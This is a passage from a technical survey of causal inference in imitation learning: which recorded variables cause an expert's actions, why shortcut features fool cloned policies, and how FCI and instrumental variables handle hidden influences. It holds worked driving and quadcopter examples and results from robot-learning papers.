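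The same thing happens with a log of night and midday driving that contains no dusk. Suppose the car records the light outside and the light in the cabin, and the driver turns on the headlights at night. Either reading is enough to tell night from day, and the small differences between the two don't affect the headlights, so each reading is a minimal sufficient set. If the log included enough drives at dusk to join the night and midday ranges, at least one of the readings would pass the test, by the condition that Peters proves.

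In such cases an analyst can often say what information the expert responds to without knowing which variable supplies it. Boege restates a theorem from information theory about two variables that each make the other redundant. Both are then redundant given their common part, which is the most detailed quantity computable from either variable alone. For the two light readings, the common part is whether it is night or day, so the analyst knows that the driver responds to that distinction but not which reading it comes from.

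### Small errors that make the wrong set look certain

Even a slight disagreement between tied variables can show which of them is a cause, as in the earlier brake-light examples, but it can also lead to the wrong answer. Wang and Wang prove that if an outcome has several minimal sufficient sets, one can choose any of them and make it the only one by adding random noise, however small, to every variable outside it.

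Suppose a person fills in the pedestrian column by watching video and mislabels one frame in a thousand, while the alert column comes straight from the car's electronics. When the columns disagree, the alert column is correct, because the alert still matches whether a pedestrian was there. The driver's braking therefore follows the alert column in those frames. The full-conditional test accepts L and V and rejects P, and the evidence for this result strengthens as the record grows, yet the driver may never have looked at the alert. The guarantee against false causes doesn't apply, because the record contains only a faulty copy of what the driver saw.

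If the alert itself misfires once in a thousand steps and the pedestrian column is accurate, the same few disagreements give the right answer, because the driver brakes for pedestrians when the alert is off and ignores false alarms. When only a few unusual steps separate two nearly identical variables, an analyst should therefore check whether the variables really differed in those steps or whether the difference is a recording error.

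Wang and Wang derive a more general impossibility result from this sensitivity. They ask for a measure of how strongly one variable affects another that meets three conditions.

- It changes continuously with the probabilities, so a tiny change in the data cannot cause a jump.
- If there is only one minimal sufficient set and the variable is outside it, the strength is zero.
- If there is only one and the variable is inside it, the strength is at least some positive amount, set by how much the variable adds to the rest of the set.

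No measure computed from the data can meet all three conditions near a distribution with several minimal sets. If the pedestrian variable P has noise that shrinks toward zero, {L, V} is the only minimal set along the sequence, so the strength of the alert L must stay above some positive amount. If L has the shrinking noise instead, {P, V} is the only minimal set, so the strength of L must be zero. Both sequences of distributions approach the same limit, where continuity would require the strength of L to be both positive and zero. Any score that ranks the pedestrian against the alert must therefore fail one of the conditions. Conditional mutual information, for example, gives both variables a score of zero in the tied record, although at least one of them is a cause.

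### Listing the minimal sufficient sets

Most methods for selecting variables return a single set, even when several sets predict equally well. The choice of set can depend on column order or chance, and that set may omit a real cause in favour of its copy. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, studied this problem in cancer research, where different analyses of the same gene measurements often produced different sets of genes that predicted the disease equally well. They proposed an algorithm, TIE*, that looks for every minimal set.

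TIE* first uses an existing method to find one minimal set, which for the driver might be {P, V}. It then removes some variables from the data and runs the method again. Without P, the method finds {L, V}, which predicts braking as well as the first set, so TIE* adds it to the list. Without V, the best remaining prediction is worse, so TIE* discards the result. The search continues until there are no subsets left to remove. The list is complete if the underlying method suits the data and every statistical comparison is correct.

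The list of minimal sets can be very long. If each of ten causes has one copy in the record, an analyst can choose either member of each pair, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets. Thirty pairs give more than a billion. No algorithm can print that many sets quickly, but a table of the thirty pairs contains the same information.

In practice the number of sets is often manageable. Statnikov and Aliferis recovered all 72 minimal sets in an artificial problem, both with 30 variables and with 1,000. On six real collections of gene measurements, each with more than 10,000 probes, the search finished within several hours on an ordinary workstation. They also generated data that imitated real gene measurements, in samples of up to 30,000. The number of equally predictive sets fell at first as the sample grew, which shows that small samples had produced some of the ambiguity. Once the sample reached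 4,500, the number stayed between 160 and 644, so the remaining ambiguity was a property of the genes.

In *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (2013), Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues developed TIE* into a family of algorithms and compared it with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 data sets from a range of fields. Wang and Wang summarise the results for nine algorithms on 13 of these data sets. Five of the nine returned several minimal sets for all 13 data sets, and the lowest count for any algorithm was six. All nine returned several sets for only four data sets. Ties therefore seem common in real data, but the algorithms often differ on which data sets have them. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos later found similar solutions with a method often orders of magnitude faster than TIE*, and added a way to draw many solutions as one compact graph.

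An analyst who only wants the certain causes can skip the list and run one full-conditional test per variable. One more test shows whether anything is undecided, by checking whether the rejected variables together still carry information about the action given all the accepted ones. If they don't, the accepted variables are sufficient, and since every minimal set contains them, they are the only minimal set. If the rejected variables do carry information, there must be several minimal sets. In the alert example, the per-variable tests accept only V, and P and L together clearly add information about the action. For twenty variables, this takes 21 tests. The list is useful for the next step, finding out which variables can stand in for which.

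Counting how many minimal sets include a variable does not help decide whether it is a cause. If the record contains the pedestrian and one copy of it, the pedestrian appears in half of the sets. With nine copies, it appears in a tenth of them, even though the driver behaves the same way. Statnikov and Aliferis similarly warn that frequent appearance is only a rough guide to which genes are close to the disease process.

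### Predicting an agent under new conditions

One way to go beyond the visited states is to assume that the expert is pursuing a goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Google DeepMind researchers Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, works out how much more an observer can infer under this assumption. They consider an AI system that picks the decision with the highest expected utility under its internal model of cause and effect. Utility is a score Y between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see.

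They make two further assumptions. The first, which they call grounding, is that the agent is right about the effect of every decision in its training environment. The second is that every combination of values has positive probability in the records, so the observer can work out those effects too. The second assumption rules out an agent that always makes the same decision in the same situation, but it could hold for one that is still exploring.

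The observer wants to know what the agent will decide in context c after an intervention sets some variables Z to the value z and the agent learns of this. The records don't reveal the agent's internal model, only a range of models that would fit. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if at least one decision, d′, is inferior under every model in the range. Their first theorem gives the exact condition. For any decision d, let p_d be the share of cases under d that have both Z = z and context c, m_d the average utility in those cases, and g_d the share of cases in which Z did not have the value z by itself. The observer can rule out d′ if and only if some other decision d satisfies

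m_d p_d / (p_d + g_d) > (m_d′ p_d′ + g_d′) / (p_d′ + g_d′).

The left-hand side is the worst average outcome d could have after the intervention, and the right-hand side is the best d′ could have. The gap between worst and best comes from the share g of cases, because nobody has seen how those cases would turn out with Z set to z. The left-hand side counts them all as ending up in context c with utility 0, and the right-hand side counts them all as ending up there with utility 1. If Z always equals z in training, both sides reduce to ordinary averages, which the observer can compare. If Z almost never equals z, the left-hand side is near 0 and the right-hand side is near 1, so the observer can't rule anything out.

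Their medical example shows how demanding the condition is. An AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure Z is coded as 0 or 1, and the outcome is good (Y = 1) or bad (Y = 0). The records show the following shares of patients.

| Blood pressure and outcome | Under treatment 0 | Under treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1, good | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Z = 1, bad | 0.2 | 0 |
| Z = 0, good | 0.2 | 0.2 |
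| Z = 0, bad | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The records don't determine which treatment is better for them. Among patients who already had Z = 1, treatment 1 worked for everyone and treatment 0 worked for half. But 60 percent of patients had Z = 0, and the records don't show how they would respond if the drug changed it to 1. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the table exactly. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for 80 percent of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent.

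With no context to condition on, the worst-case advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is the share with Z = 1 and a good outcome under treatment 1, plus the share with Z = 1 and a bad outcome under treatment 0, minus 1. This is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other has a positive worst-case advantage, so the observer can rule out neither. This would be true for any pattern of outcomes. Only 40 percent of patients have Z = 1 under each treatment, so the two shares add up to at most 0.8 and the worst-case advantage is always negative.

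Weaker assumptions widen the range further. If the agent's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent knows that something about Z has changed but not what, records of its behaviour cannot rule out any decision. Evidence that the agent also understands other environments can narrow the range.

Identifying which variables cause an expert's actions is a different problem from predicting what the expert will do when conditions change, and solving one may leave the other unsolved. If every combination of values occurs in the records, as Bellot and colleagues assume, the full-conditional test can identify all the recorded inputs to the agent's current policy. But the agent is still hard to predict, because it may adopt a new policy when it learns that conditions have changed. An intervention in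 the definition of S changes only the policy's inputs, not the policy itself. A driver who doesn't know that someone has rewired the alert keeps following the same rule, but may stop looking at the alert after learning of the change.

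## Why the wrong variables can predict the expert's actions well

Full coverage guarantees only that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. The combinations that distinguish a cause from a nuisance variable may be so rare that a real log contains few or none of them.

### Counting the informative steps

Take again the driver who brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the way, and suppose that pedestrians arrive or leave with probability 0.001 at each step. The brake light then agrees with the pedestrian in 99.9 percent of steps, and only the remaining steps can tell the pedestrian rule from the light rule. A log of 1,000 steps contains one of them on average, and the probability that it contains none is

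0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of such logs therefore fit both rules perfectly. An analyst needs about 3,000 steps for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one step where the rules disagree. Even if the analyst allows for one driver error in 100 steps, one such disagreement favours the right rule by 99 to 1, and two favour it by 9,801 to 1.

Logging more often doesn't help. The light lags one step behind, so each arrival or departure produces one step of disagreement, however short the steps are. Logging a thousand rows a second instead of ten gives the analyst a hundred times as many rows but the same number of informative ones.

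Successive frames are also far from independent. By the standard formula for a correlated series, 100,000 steps of this log estimate how often a pedestrian is present about as precisely as 100 independent observations would. Treating each row as independent is especially risky when the policy noise persists. A driver whose attention lapses for ten seconds can make 100 linked errors, which an ordinary test would count as 100 separate errors.

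### What held-out accuracy rewards

Engineers usually check a cloned policy by its accuracy on demonstrations held out from training. If they hold out random frames, almost every test frame closely matches a training frame recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later. Holding out whole trips avoids this, but the light is still correlated with the pedestrian on the new trips.

On 1,000 held-out steps, the pedestrian rule scores 100 percent and the light rule averages 99.9 percent. In 37 percent of such test sets, the two rules get the same score. A clone that uses both variables can also score 100 percent, so accuracy is no reason to drop the light.

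A clone that relies on the wrong variable can even predict the expert's actions better than one that relies on the cause. If an image network recognises pedestrians in 99 percent of frames and the light in all of them, a clone that relies on pedestrians scores 99 percent and one that relies on the light scores 99.9. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states more generally that a shortcut arises when a nuisance feature correlates with the cause and is easier to learn, even if the cause predicts the action better.

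The scores change once the clone is driving, because the light then shows the clone's own last action. A clone that follows the light repeats its first action forever, so over a long run it is right about half the time.

### Why no test can do without assumptions

A better statistical test would not remove the difficulty. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test of conditional independence can offer a general guarantee when the conditioning variables are continuous. If a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent for every distribution with a density in which the action is independent of X_i given the other variables, then its chance of detecting a real dependence is also at most 5 percent, whatever the dependence and however large the sample.

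The proof works by encoding one variable in another. For example, a driver's braking might depend on the distance to a pedestrian even when the car's speed is known. We can round the distance and write its digits into the logged speed, so many decimal places down that the numbers barely change. The test then gives almost the same results on the altered log. But the distance can now be read off from the speed, so it adds nothing once the speed is known, and any dependence the test reports is false. A test that would detect the real dependence in the original log must therefore raise false alarms on logs like the altered one.

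The theorem shows that the analyst has to rule out even implausible relationships by assumption, such as a speedometer reading that encodes the presence of pedestrians in its tenth decimal place. Analysts usually do this by assuming that the variables depend on one another smoothly. The theorem doesn't apply to a log of yes-or-no variables, because an analyst can split the log by the values of the other variables and run an ordinary independence test in each group. That works for a pedestrian and a light, but with twenty variables most of the groups are empty.

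Shah and Peters' test averages the same product of prediction errors as Soleymani and colleagues' method, but does not assume a linear policy. Its false-positive rate is approximately right in large samples if the regressions that predict the action and X_i are accurate enough, roughly if the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This assumption is more manageable because analysts have more experience judging a regression than guessing the form of a whole joint distribution.

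The test misses any dependence that averages to zero. If a cue makes a driver steer left on some roads and right on others, the products can cancel even when the log includes the type of road. The theory also assumes independent samples, so an analyst of driving logs needs to justify treating frames as independent.

### The evidence from 2019 and 2020

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues measured the effect of adding one nuisance variable to a clone's input. For each of MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games, they trained two clones with the same network design on the same demonstrations. One clone also saw the expert's previous action, which the expert had not used. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen.

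Clones trained with and without the previous action as an input both reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the clones without it approached the expert's reward, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the clone that saw the previous action predicted held-out actions better but played worse. The comparison is clean, but the researchers added the nuisance variable themselves.

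A more natural case they cited is *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), which trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The expert was the game's own navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames. Each policy received the view through the windscreen and an overhead map of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions the map also showed the car's own recent positions.

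| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions per 100 metres | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Wang and colleagues call the loss perplexity but calculate it as a negative log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, the two values correspond to typical probabilities of 0.43 and 0.37 for the action the expert took. The history therefore improved prediction substantially, but the car covered only about half the distance before the game had to take over. Versions with a map that always had north at the top showed the same reversal. The collision rates varied widely between runs, with a spread of 5.72 around the figure of 6.49.

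Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the expert's data. If so, it is an unusual kind, because ordinary overfitting makes held-out predictions worse. The clone's reliance on its own recent path would explain this pattern better, although they did not test this by experimenting on the clone's inputs.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether policies copy previous actions. They give the example of a car that waits at a red light and starts moving when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats its previous action matches this demonstration except at the instant the car starts moving, but on the road it would stay stopped at the light.

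Clones for six simulated robots learned from pairs of successive frames, with velocities hidden. A small network then learned to predict each next action from the previous nine, using either the expert's runs or the clone's. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. The prediction error for the clone was about 1/8 of the expert's in Hopper and about 1/38 in Humanoid. More predictable clones also tended to earn less reward, and some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

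The second frame helps the clone copy the last action, but it also reveals velocity, which is one of the causes of the expert's actions. Adding this frame raised the clone's average reward in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah, the reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with the expert's 1,336.

Wen and colleagues reduced the copying by training the clone's internal representation to discard information about the previous action, except what it shares with the next action. In Hopper this raised the reward from 293 to 683, while the error on held-out actions grew more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948. An engineer choosing by held-out error would have picked the worse controller. The researchers had to specify in advance that the previous action was the nuisance variable, so the method doesn't discover the expert's causes.

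### Is anything confounded?

Spencer and colleagues replied in 2021 that these failures are not a problem of causal inference. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder, but Spencer and colleagues point out that both are recorded. Observing a state therefore tells us as much about the expert's action as setting that state would, and nothing is confounded. If a clone fails, they conclude, the cause must be finite data or a misspecified model, one that cannot represent the expert's policy.

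"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" argues that the clone relies on features that predict the expert well but are strongly affected by the clone's own actions. One mistake changes the next input, which makes another mistake more likely. The paper calls this feedback-driven covariate shift and distinguishes three regimes.

- In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert policy. Engineers should collect more data and use a broad class of models.
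- In the hard regime, the model cannot represent the expert policy and the clone may reach states the expert never visits, so the density ratio is infinite. Total error can then grow with the square of the number of steps, unless someone can keep asking the expert what to do.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the model still cannot represent the policy, but the expert visits every state the clone visits, at least occasionally. The density ratio then has some maximum value C.

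For the Goldilocks regime they prove that

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + min(TCuε, T²ε).

Here J is the total expected cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and ε is the clone's error rate in the states the expert visits. The factor u limits how much one wrong action can add to the total cost. It equals 1 if the cost counts disagreements with the expert.

The brake light shows how the bound works. Let T be 100,000 and let a clone follow the light, which is on at the start of half its runs. Its error rate on the expert's record is ε = 0.001, which suggests 100 errors. But over a long run the clone spends a quarter of its time with a pedestrian in the way and the light off, while the expert spends only 0.0005 of the time in that state. The density ratio is therefore 0.25/0.0005 = 500, and the bound is

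100,000 × 500 × 0.001 = 50,000 errors.

That is half of all steps, which is how often this clone is wrong in the long run.

Spencer and colleagues propose running the clone in a simulator to estimate the density ratio, then weighting each recorded step by that ratio. The rare steps in which light and pedestrian disagree then each get a weight of 500, which raises the light rule's error on the demonstrations from 0.001 to 0.5. The demonstrations already contained this evidence against the light rule, but ordinary training gave it almost no weight.

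They also questioned the benchmarks. With 25 expert runs per task, plain cloning scored close to the expert in most of the standard tasks they tried, including Hopper (3,258 against the expert's 3,554). In a further comparison, they added the previous action to the clone's inputs. The table gives average rewards (higher is better).

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
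| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

The previous action made little difference in the first five tasks. Average rewards fell in Walker2d and Ant, but results varied so much between runs that the drops are weak evidence. Spencer and colleagues say that stronger optimisation and different models also gave reasonable results where earlier papers had reported poor ones. This supports their diagnosis, because if the causal structure alone caused the clone to fail, training differently on the same kind of data should not matter.

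Spencer and colleagues' test of the previous action covers only part of the original evidence. It includes MountainCar from de Haan and colleagues' comparison but omits Hopper and the Atari games. Spencer and colleagues also ran no experiments with hidden variables like those of Wen and colleagues, but they accept that an unrecorded common cause would make a clone fail even with unlimited data.

They are right on the theoretical point, and "confounded" is a misleading name for a problem in which every relevant variable is recorded. But their argument assumes unlimited data with full coverage, and we can't tell from it how close a given log comes to that. A flexible model is also not enough by itself. When a dashboard alert always coincided with the pedestrian, sixteen different policies fitted the record perfectly, and a model able to represent all sixteen could still pick the wrong one.

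The benchmark scores also aren't enough to determine what caused the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the clone that received the previous action as input did about as well as the one that didn't, and we can't tell from its reward whether it used that input.

### Measurements in recent robot policies

How much a clone copies its past actions depends on how it is trained. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated manipulation tasks. Policies trained by regression were again more predictable from their past actions than the expert was. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, depended on past actions 10 to 100 times less than the expert did, by the same measure. Training them to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future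 ones brought this dependence close to the expert's and improved their success rates.

So clones of the same expert can rely on the past too much or too little, which is another reason not to infer the expert's causes from a clone. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations still often hurts robot imitation, and that copying is only one of the reasons. Long histories also contain irrelevant patterns over time that a policy can learn.

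Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, π0, to put a pen in a holder. They collected all the demonstrations at a table 80 cm high and then tested the model at other heights, with 30 trials in each condition. Some versions received readings of the arm's own position.

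| Version | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With arm readings | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| With arm readings shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Without arm readings | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without arm readings, with wide-angle cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The policy in the first row always succeeds at the training height but fails when the table is 8 cm lower. The second row reports an experiment on the clone's input, in which shifting the arm readings restored every success, so the policy's use of those readings caused the failures. At a single table height, the arm's height above the floor and its height above the table always differ by 80 cm, so either predicts the right movement. More demonstrations at the same table would not have solved this problem, because they would still cover only one height. Across three pick-and-place tasks and two harder ones, Zhao and colleagues report that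 dropping the arm readings raised average success from 0 to 85 percent at new heights and from 6 to 64 percent at new horizontal positions.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to have its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so the background reveals the task. When three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

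Xing and colleagues reproduced the effect with a real robot arm and π0. In the training data, one camera viewpoint always appeared with one object and its instruction, and a second viewpoint always appeared with a different object and instruction. They then swapped the pairings and scored how much the policy followed the viewpoint, from 0 (not at all) to 1.

| Training data | Reliance on viewpoint | Success rate |
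|---|---|---|
| Two viewpoints, each with its own object | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus computer-generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object worked even though the swapped pairings were still missing from the training data, and the intersection property explains why it could. In the original data, viewpoint and instruction form two separate pairs, so each is redundant given the other. The third object joins the pairs into one connected graph. Recordings from the same viewpoint now show the arm doing different things under different instructions, and recordings of the third object show the arm doing the same thing from both viewpoints. A full-conditional test on the combined data would accept the instruction as a cause and reject the viewpoint.

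These gains depend on which combinations the new data add. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in simulation from two to ten but shared none between tasks, the success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that more data reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation.

Policies designed to avoid visual shortcuts still fail often. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict features of future scenes that stay the same when the visual setting changes. It succeeded in 69.1 percent of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark of robustness to visual changes. The best alternative they tested scored 11.4 percentage points lower.

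## When the expert uses information that was not recorded

The full-conditional test is guaranteed to accept no false causes only if the record contains everything the expert systematically uses. Real records often omit some of this information. A camera above a highway doesn't record sound, and a hospital database doesn't include how ill a patient looked to the doctor.

Suppose a driver pulls over on hearing a siren, which sounds in 10 percent of the logged steps. The log doesn't record sound, only whether nearby cars pull over (X). X matches the siren 95 percent of the time because the drivers of those cars can hear it too. The first driver never looks at the other cars.

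| Siren (not in the log) | Nearby cars pull over | Share of steps | Driver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.095 | Pulls over |
| Yes | No | 0.005 | Pulls over |
| No | Yes | 0.045 | Drives on |
| No | No | 0.855 | Drives on |

An analyst who cannot see the first column finds

Pr(A = 1 | X = 1) = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045) ≈ 0.68
Pr(A = 1 | X = 0) = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.855) ≈ 0.006.

The two probabilities differ, so the test accepts the nearby cars as a cause. But if an experimenter made those cars pull over, or kept them all moving, the driver would still respond only to the siren, so Pr(A = 1 | do(X = 1)) and Pr(A = 1 | do(X = 0)) are both 0.1. More data would make the analyst more confident in the false conclusion that the cars are a cause.

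Suppose a second driver can't hear sirens and sometimes copies the nearby cars, pulling over with probability 0.68 when they pull over and 0.006 when they don't. This driver and the listening driver produce the same log, although the nearby cars are a cause of the copying driver's actions and a nuisance variable for the listening driver.

Recording more effects of the siren adds false causes. Suppose the log also shows whether pedestrians stop at the kerb, which independently matches the siren 95 percent of the time. The listening driver then pulls over in 98 percent of the steps with both signs and 10 percent of those with only one. Each sign helps predict whether the driver pulls over even when the other is known, so the test accepts both as causes.

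Hidden variables can also conceal real causes. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider drones that film highway traffic but cannot see the cars' tail lights. In their numerical example, the recorded traffic situation Z is 0 or 1, and the light L of the car in front equals Z XOR U, where U is a hidden fair coin. The driver accelerates exactly when Z and L are equal, which happens when U is 0. The recorded action is therefore a fair coin toss, independent of Z, and the test rejects Z, even though changing Z while holding the light fixed would always change the action. The driver earns an average reward of 1, while a clone trained on the drone data earns 0.5.

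### Noise that lasts for several steps

The unrecorded influence can also be a disturbance that the expert doesn't respond to. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a quadcopter pilot flying in persistent wind. The wind that pushed the aircraft a moment ago helped to determine its present position and is still pushing it. Position and movement are therefore correlated for a reason unrelated to the pilot's decisions.

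A small example, worked out here, shows the size of the error. Let s_t be the aircraft's distance from the line the pilot wants to follow, and a_t its sideways movement, so that s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t. The pilot corrects half of the distance at each step, and each gust u affects two steps:

a_t = −0.5 s_t + u_t + u_{t−1}.

The gusts are independent with variance 1. The position then has variance 4, and its covariance with the present noise is 1, because both contain u_{t−1}. Regressing the movement on the position gives a weight of −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25, so a clone would correct only half as strongly as the pilot. If the analyst adds the previous movement to the candidates, its weight is 3/7, even though the pilot ignores it. The full-conditional test accepts the previous movement because it gives information about the gust that is still blowing.

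De Haan and colleagues' cloning experiments had no such hidden influence. Here there is one, and a clone stays wrong even with unlimited data.

### What FCI can conclude

The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) searches for causal graphs without assuming that the record includes every common cause. According to *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery* (2018), it assumes faithfulness to an unknown acyclic graph that may contain hidden variables, and reconstructs as much of that graph as the independences allow. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) explains that FCI starts much like PC but then applies more orientation rules.

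FCI's output differs from PC's in the marks at the ends of each link. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that the independences do not determine which.

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → A | X causes A, perhaps through other variables |
| X ↔ A | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden common cause |
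| X o→ A | A does not cause X, but X may or may not cause A |

On the siren log, FCI keeps the edge between X and A because they are dependent. Timestamps rule out an arrow from the action (A) to the nearby cars (X), which leaves X o→ A. This edge is consistent with the copying driver, the listening driver, and a driver who does both. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) proves that FCI, with its full set of rules, finds every arrowhead and tail shared by all the graphs that fit the independences, so no other algorithm working from the same independences could remove the circle.

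Another recorded variable sometimes can. Suppose a lane-closure sign faces only the neighbouring lane and lights up at random. When it is lit, the nearby cars always pull over; when it is off, they behave as before. The log shows when it was lit. For the listening driver,

- the probability of pulling over is 0.1 whether the sign is lit or not
- when the nearby cars have pulled over, the probability is 0.1 if the sign is lit and 0.68 if it is off.

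The sign and the action, A, are independent, but become dependent given the nearby cars' behaviour, X. FCI therefore treats X as a common effect and puts an arrowhead at X. With the timestamps, this gives X ↔ A, so the nearby cars' behaviour is not a cause of the action. The full-conditional test does worse when the sign is added. Among steps where the nearby cars behave the same way, the action depends on the sign, so the test accepts the sign as a cause as well as the cars' behaviour.

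The copying driver pulls over with probability 0.68 when the sign is lit and 0.1 when it is off, but the sign adds no information once the nearby cars' behaviour is known. If a hidden cause affected both the cars and the action, the sign would be informative when the cars' behaviour was held fixed, as it was for the listening driver. Because it is not, FCI can draw X → A. Without timestamps, FCI would also need two independent influences on X. *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012) calls that four-variable pattern a Y structure and explains that its final arrow is a causal effect with no hidden common cause.

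Other arrows in the output are less informative. *A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) points out that even when the output contains X → A, X and A may also have a hidden common cause, unless the arrow is "visible", meaning that the surrounding links rule one out. The tail at X also doesn't show that X affects A directly.

All of this depends on faithfulness. A third driver could watch both the sign and the cars, and pull over with exactly the probabilities in the listening driver's log. The two influences would then cancel, leaving the action independent of the sign. Such a cancellation is implausible for a lane-closure sign, but skilled control routinely produces similar ones, and FCI would draw the wrong conclusions from them, just as PC does.

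### Past states as instruments

The lane-closure sign is an instrument, a variable used to isolate the effect of X on A when the two share a hidden cause. An instrument must be correlated with X, independent of the hidden cause, and unable to affect A except through X. If an analyst knows that the sign meets these conditions, any difference in the driver's behaviour between lit and unlit steps shows that the nearby cars are a cause of that behaviour. The analyst then relies on knowledge about the sign instead of the faithfulness assumption.

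Swamy and colleagues take their instrument from the recorded data. In the quadcopter example, the previous position was determined before the gust u_{t−1}, so it is independent of the noise in the present movement. Its covariance is 3 with the present position and −1.5 with the present movement, and the ratio, −1.5/3 = −0.5, is the pilot's true correction. If the previous movement is also a candidate cause, the analyst can use the last two positions as instruments. The weights are then −0.5 for the position and 0 for the previous movement, which is not a true cause.

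For nonlinear policies, the same idea becomes the requirement that, given the earlier state, the average error be zero:

E[a_t − π(s_t) | s_{t−1}] = 0.

Swamy and colleagues propose two algorithms based on this condition, one of which needs a simulator. On two simulated running robots with added noise, both did much better than cloning and came close to the expert once they had enough data.

The method assumes that the noise is added to the action. Without that assumption, an instrument gives only upper and lower bounds on the policy. The method also assumes that the expert has no memory, because an instrument must affect the action only through X, and a pilot who responds directly to the previous position violates that condition. The analyst must therefore make assumptions about what information the expert can use, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

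The noise must also end soon enough. If each gust lasts three steps, the position one step back is no longer independent of the present noise. In the quadcopter example, cloning then gives a weight of −0.16, and using the position one step back as the instrument gives −0.34. Using the position two steps back gives the correct −0.5. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* that Swamy and colleagues' methods performed substantially worse when the noise lasted three steps instead of two.

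Zeng and colleagues therefore test which past state is a valid instrument. They choose a policy whose errors average zero given the candidate state, then check whether the errors are independent of that state. They prove that every candidate passes this check in a linear system with normal noise, so the check is useless there. An analyst can always pick a weight that makes the errors uncorrelated with the candidate, and uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are independent. When the noise is not normal, an invalid instrument leaves a dependence that the check can detect.

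Positions from further back are weaker instruments because they are less correlated with the present position. With two-step gusts, the correlation is 0.75 at one step back and halves with each further step. At five steps back it is 0.047, and the analyst needs roughly 256 times as much data as at one step for the same precision.

If the noise never fully dies out, no earlier state is a valid instrument, and we may be unable to tell from the record whether the expert uses the state at all. For example, two pilots start on the line in still air. Here w is the wind and e is a fresh random change in it.

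- The first corrects half of the distance, in a wind that keeps whatever strength it has gained: a_t = −0.5 s_t + w_t, with w_t = w_{t−1} + e_t.
- The second ignores the position, in a wind that loses half its strength at each step: a_t = w_t, with w_t = 0.5 w_{t−1} + e_t.

Substituting each pair of equations into s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t gives the same result for both pilots:

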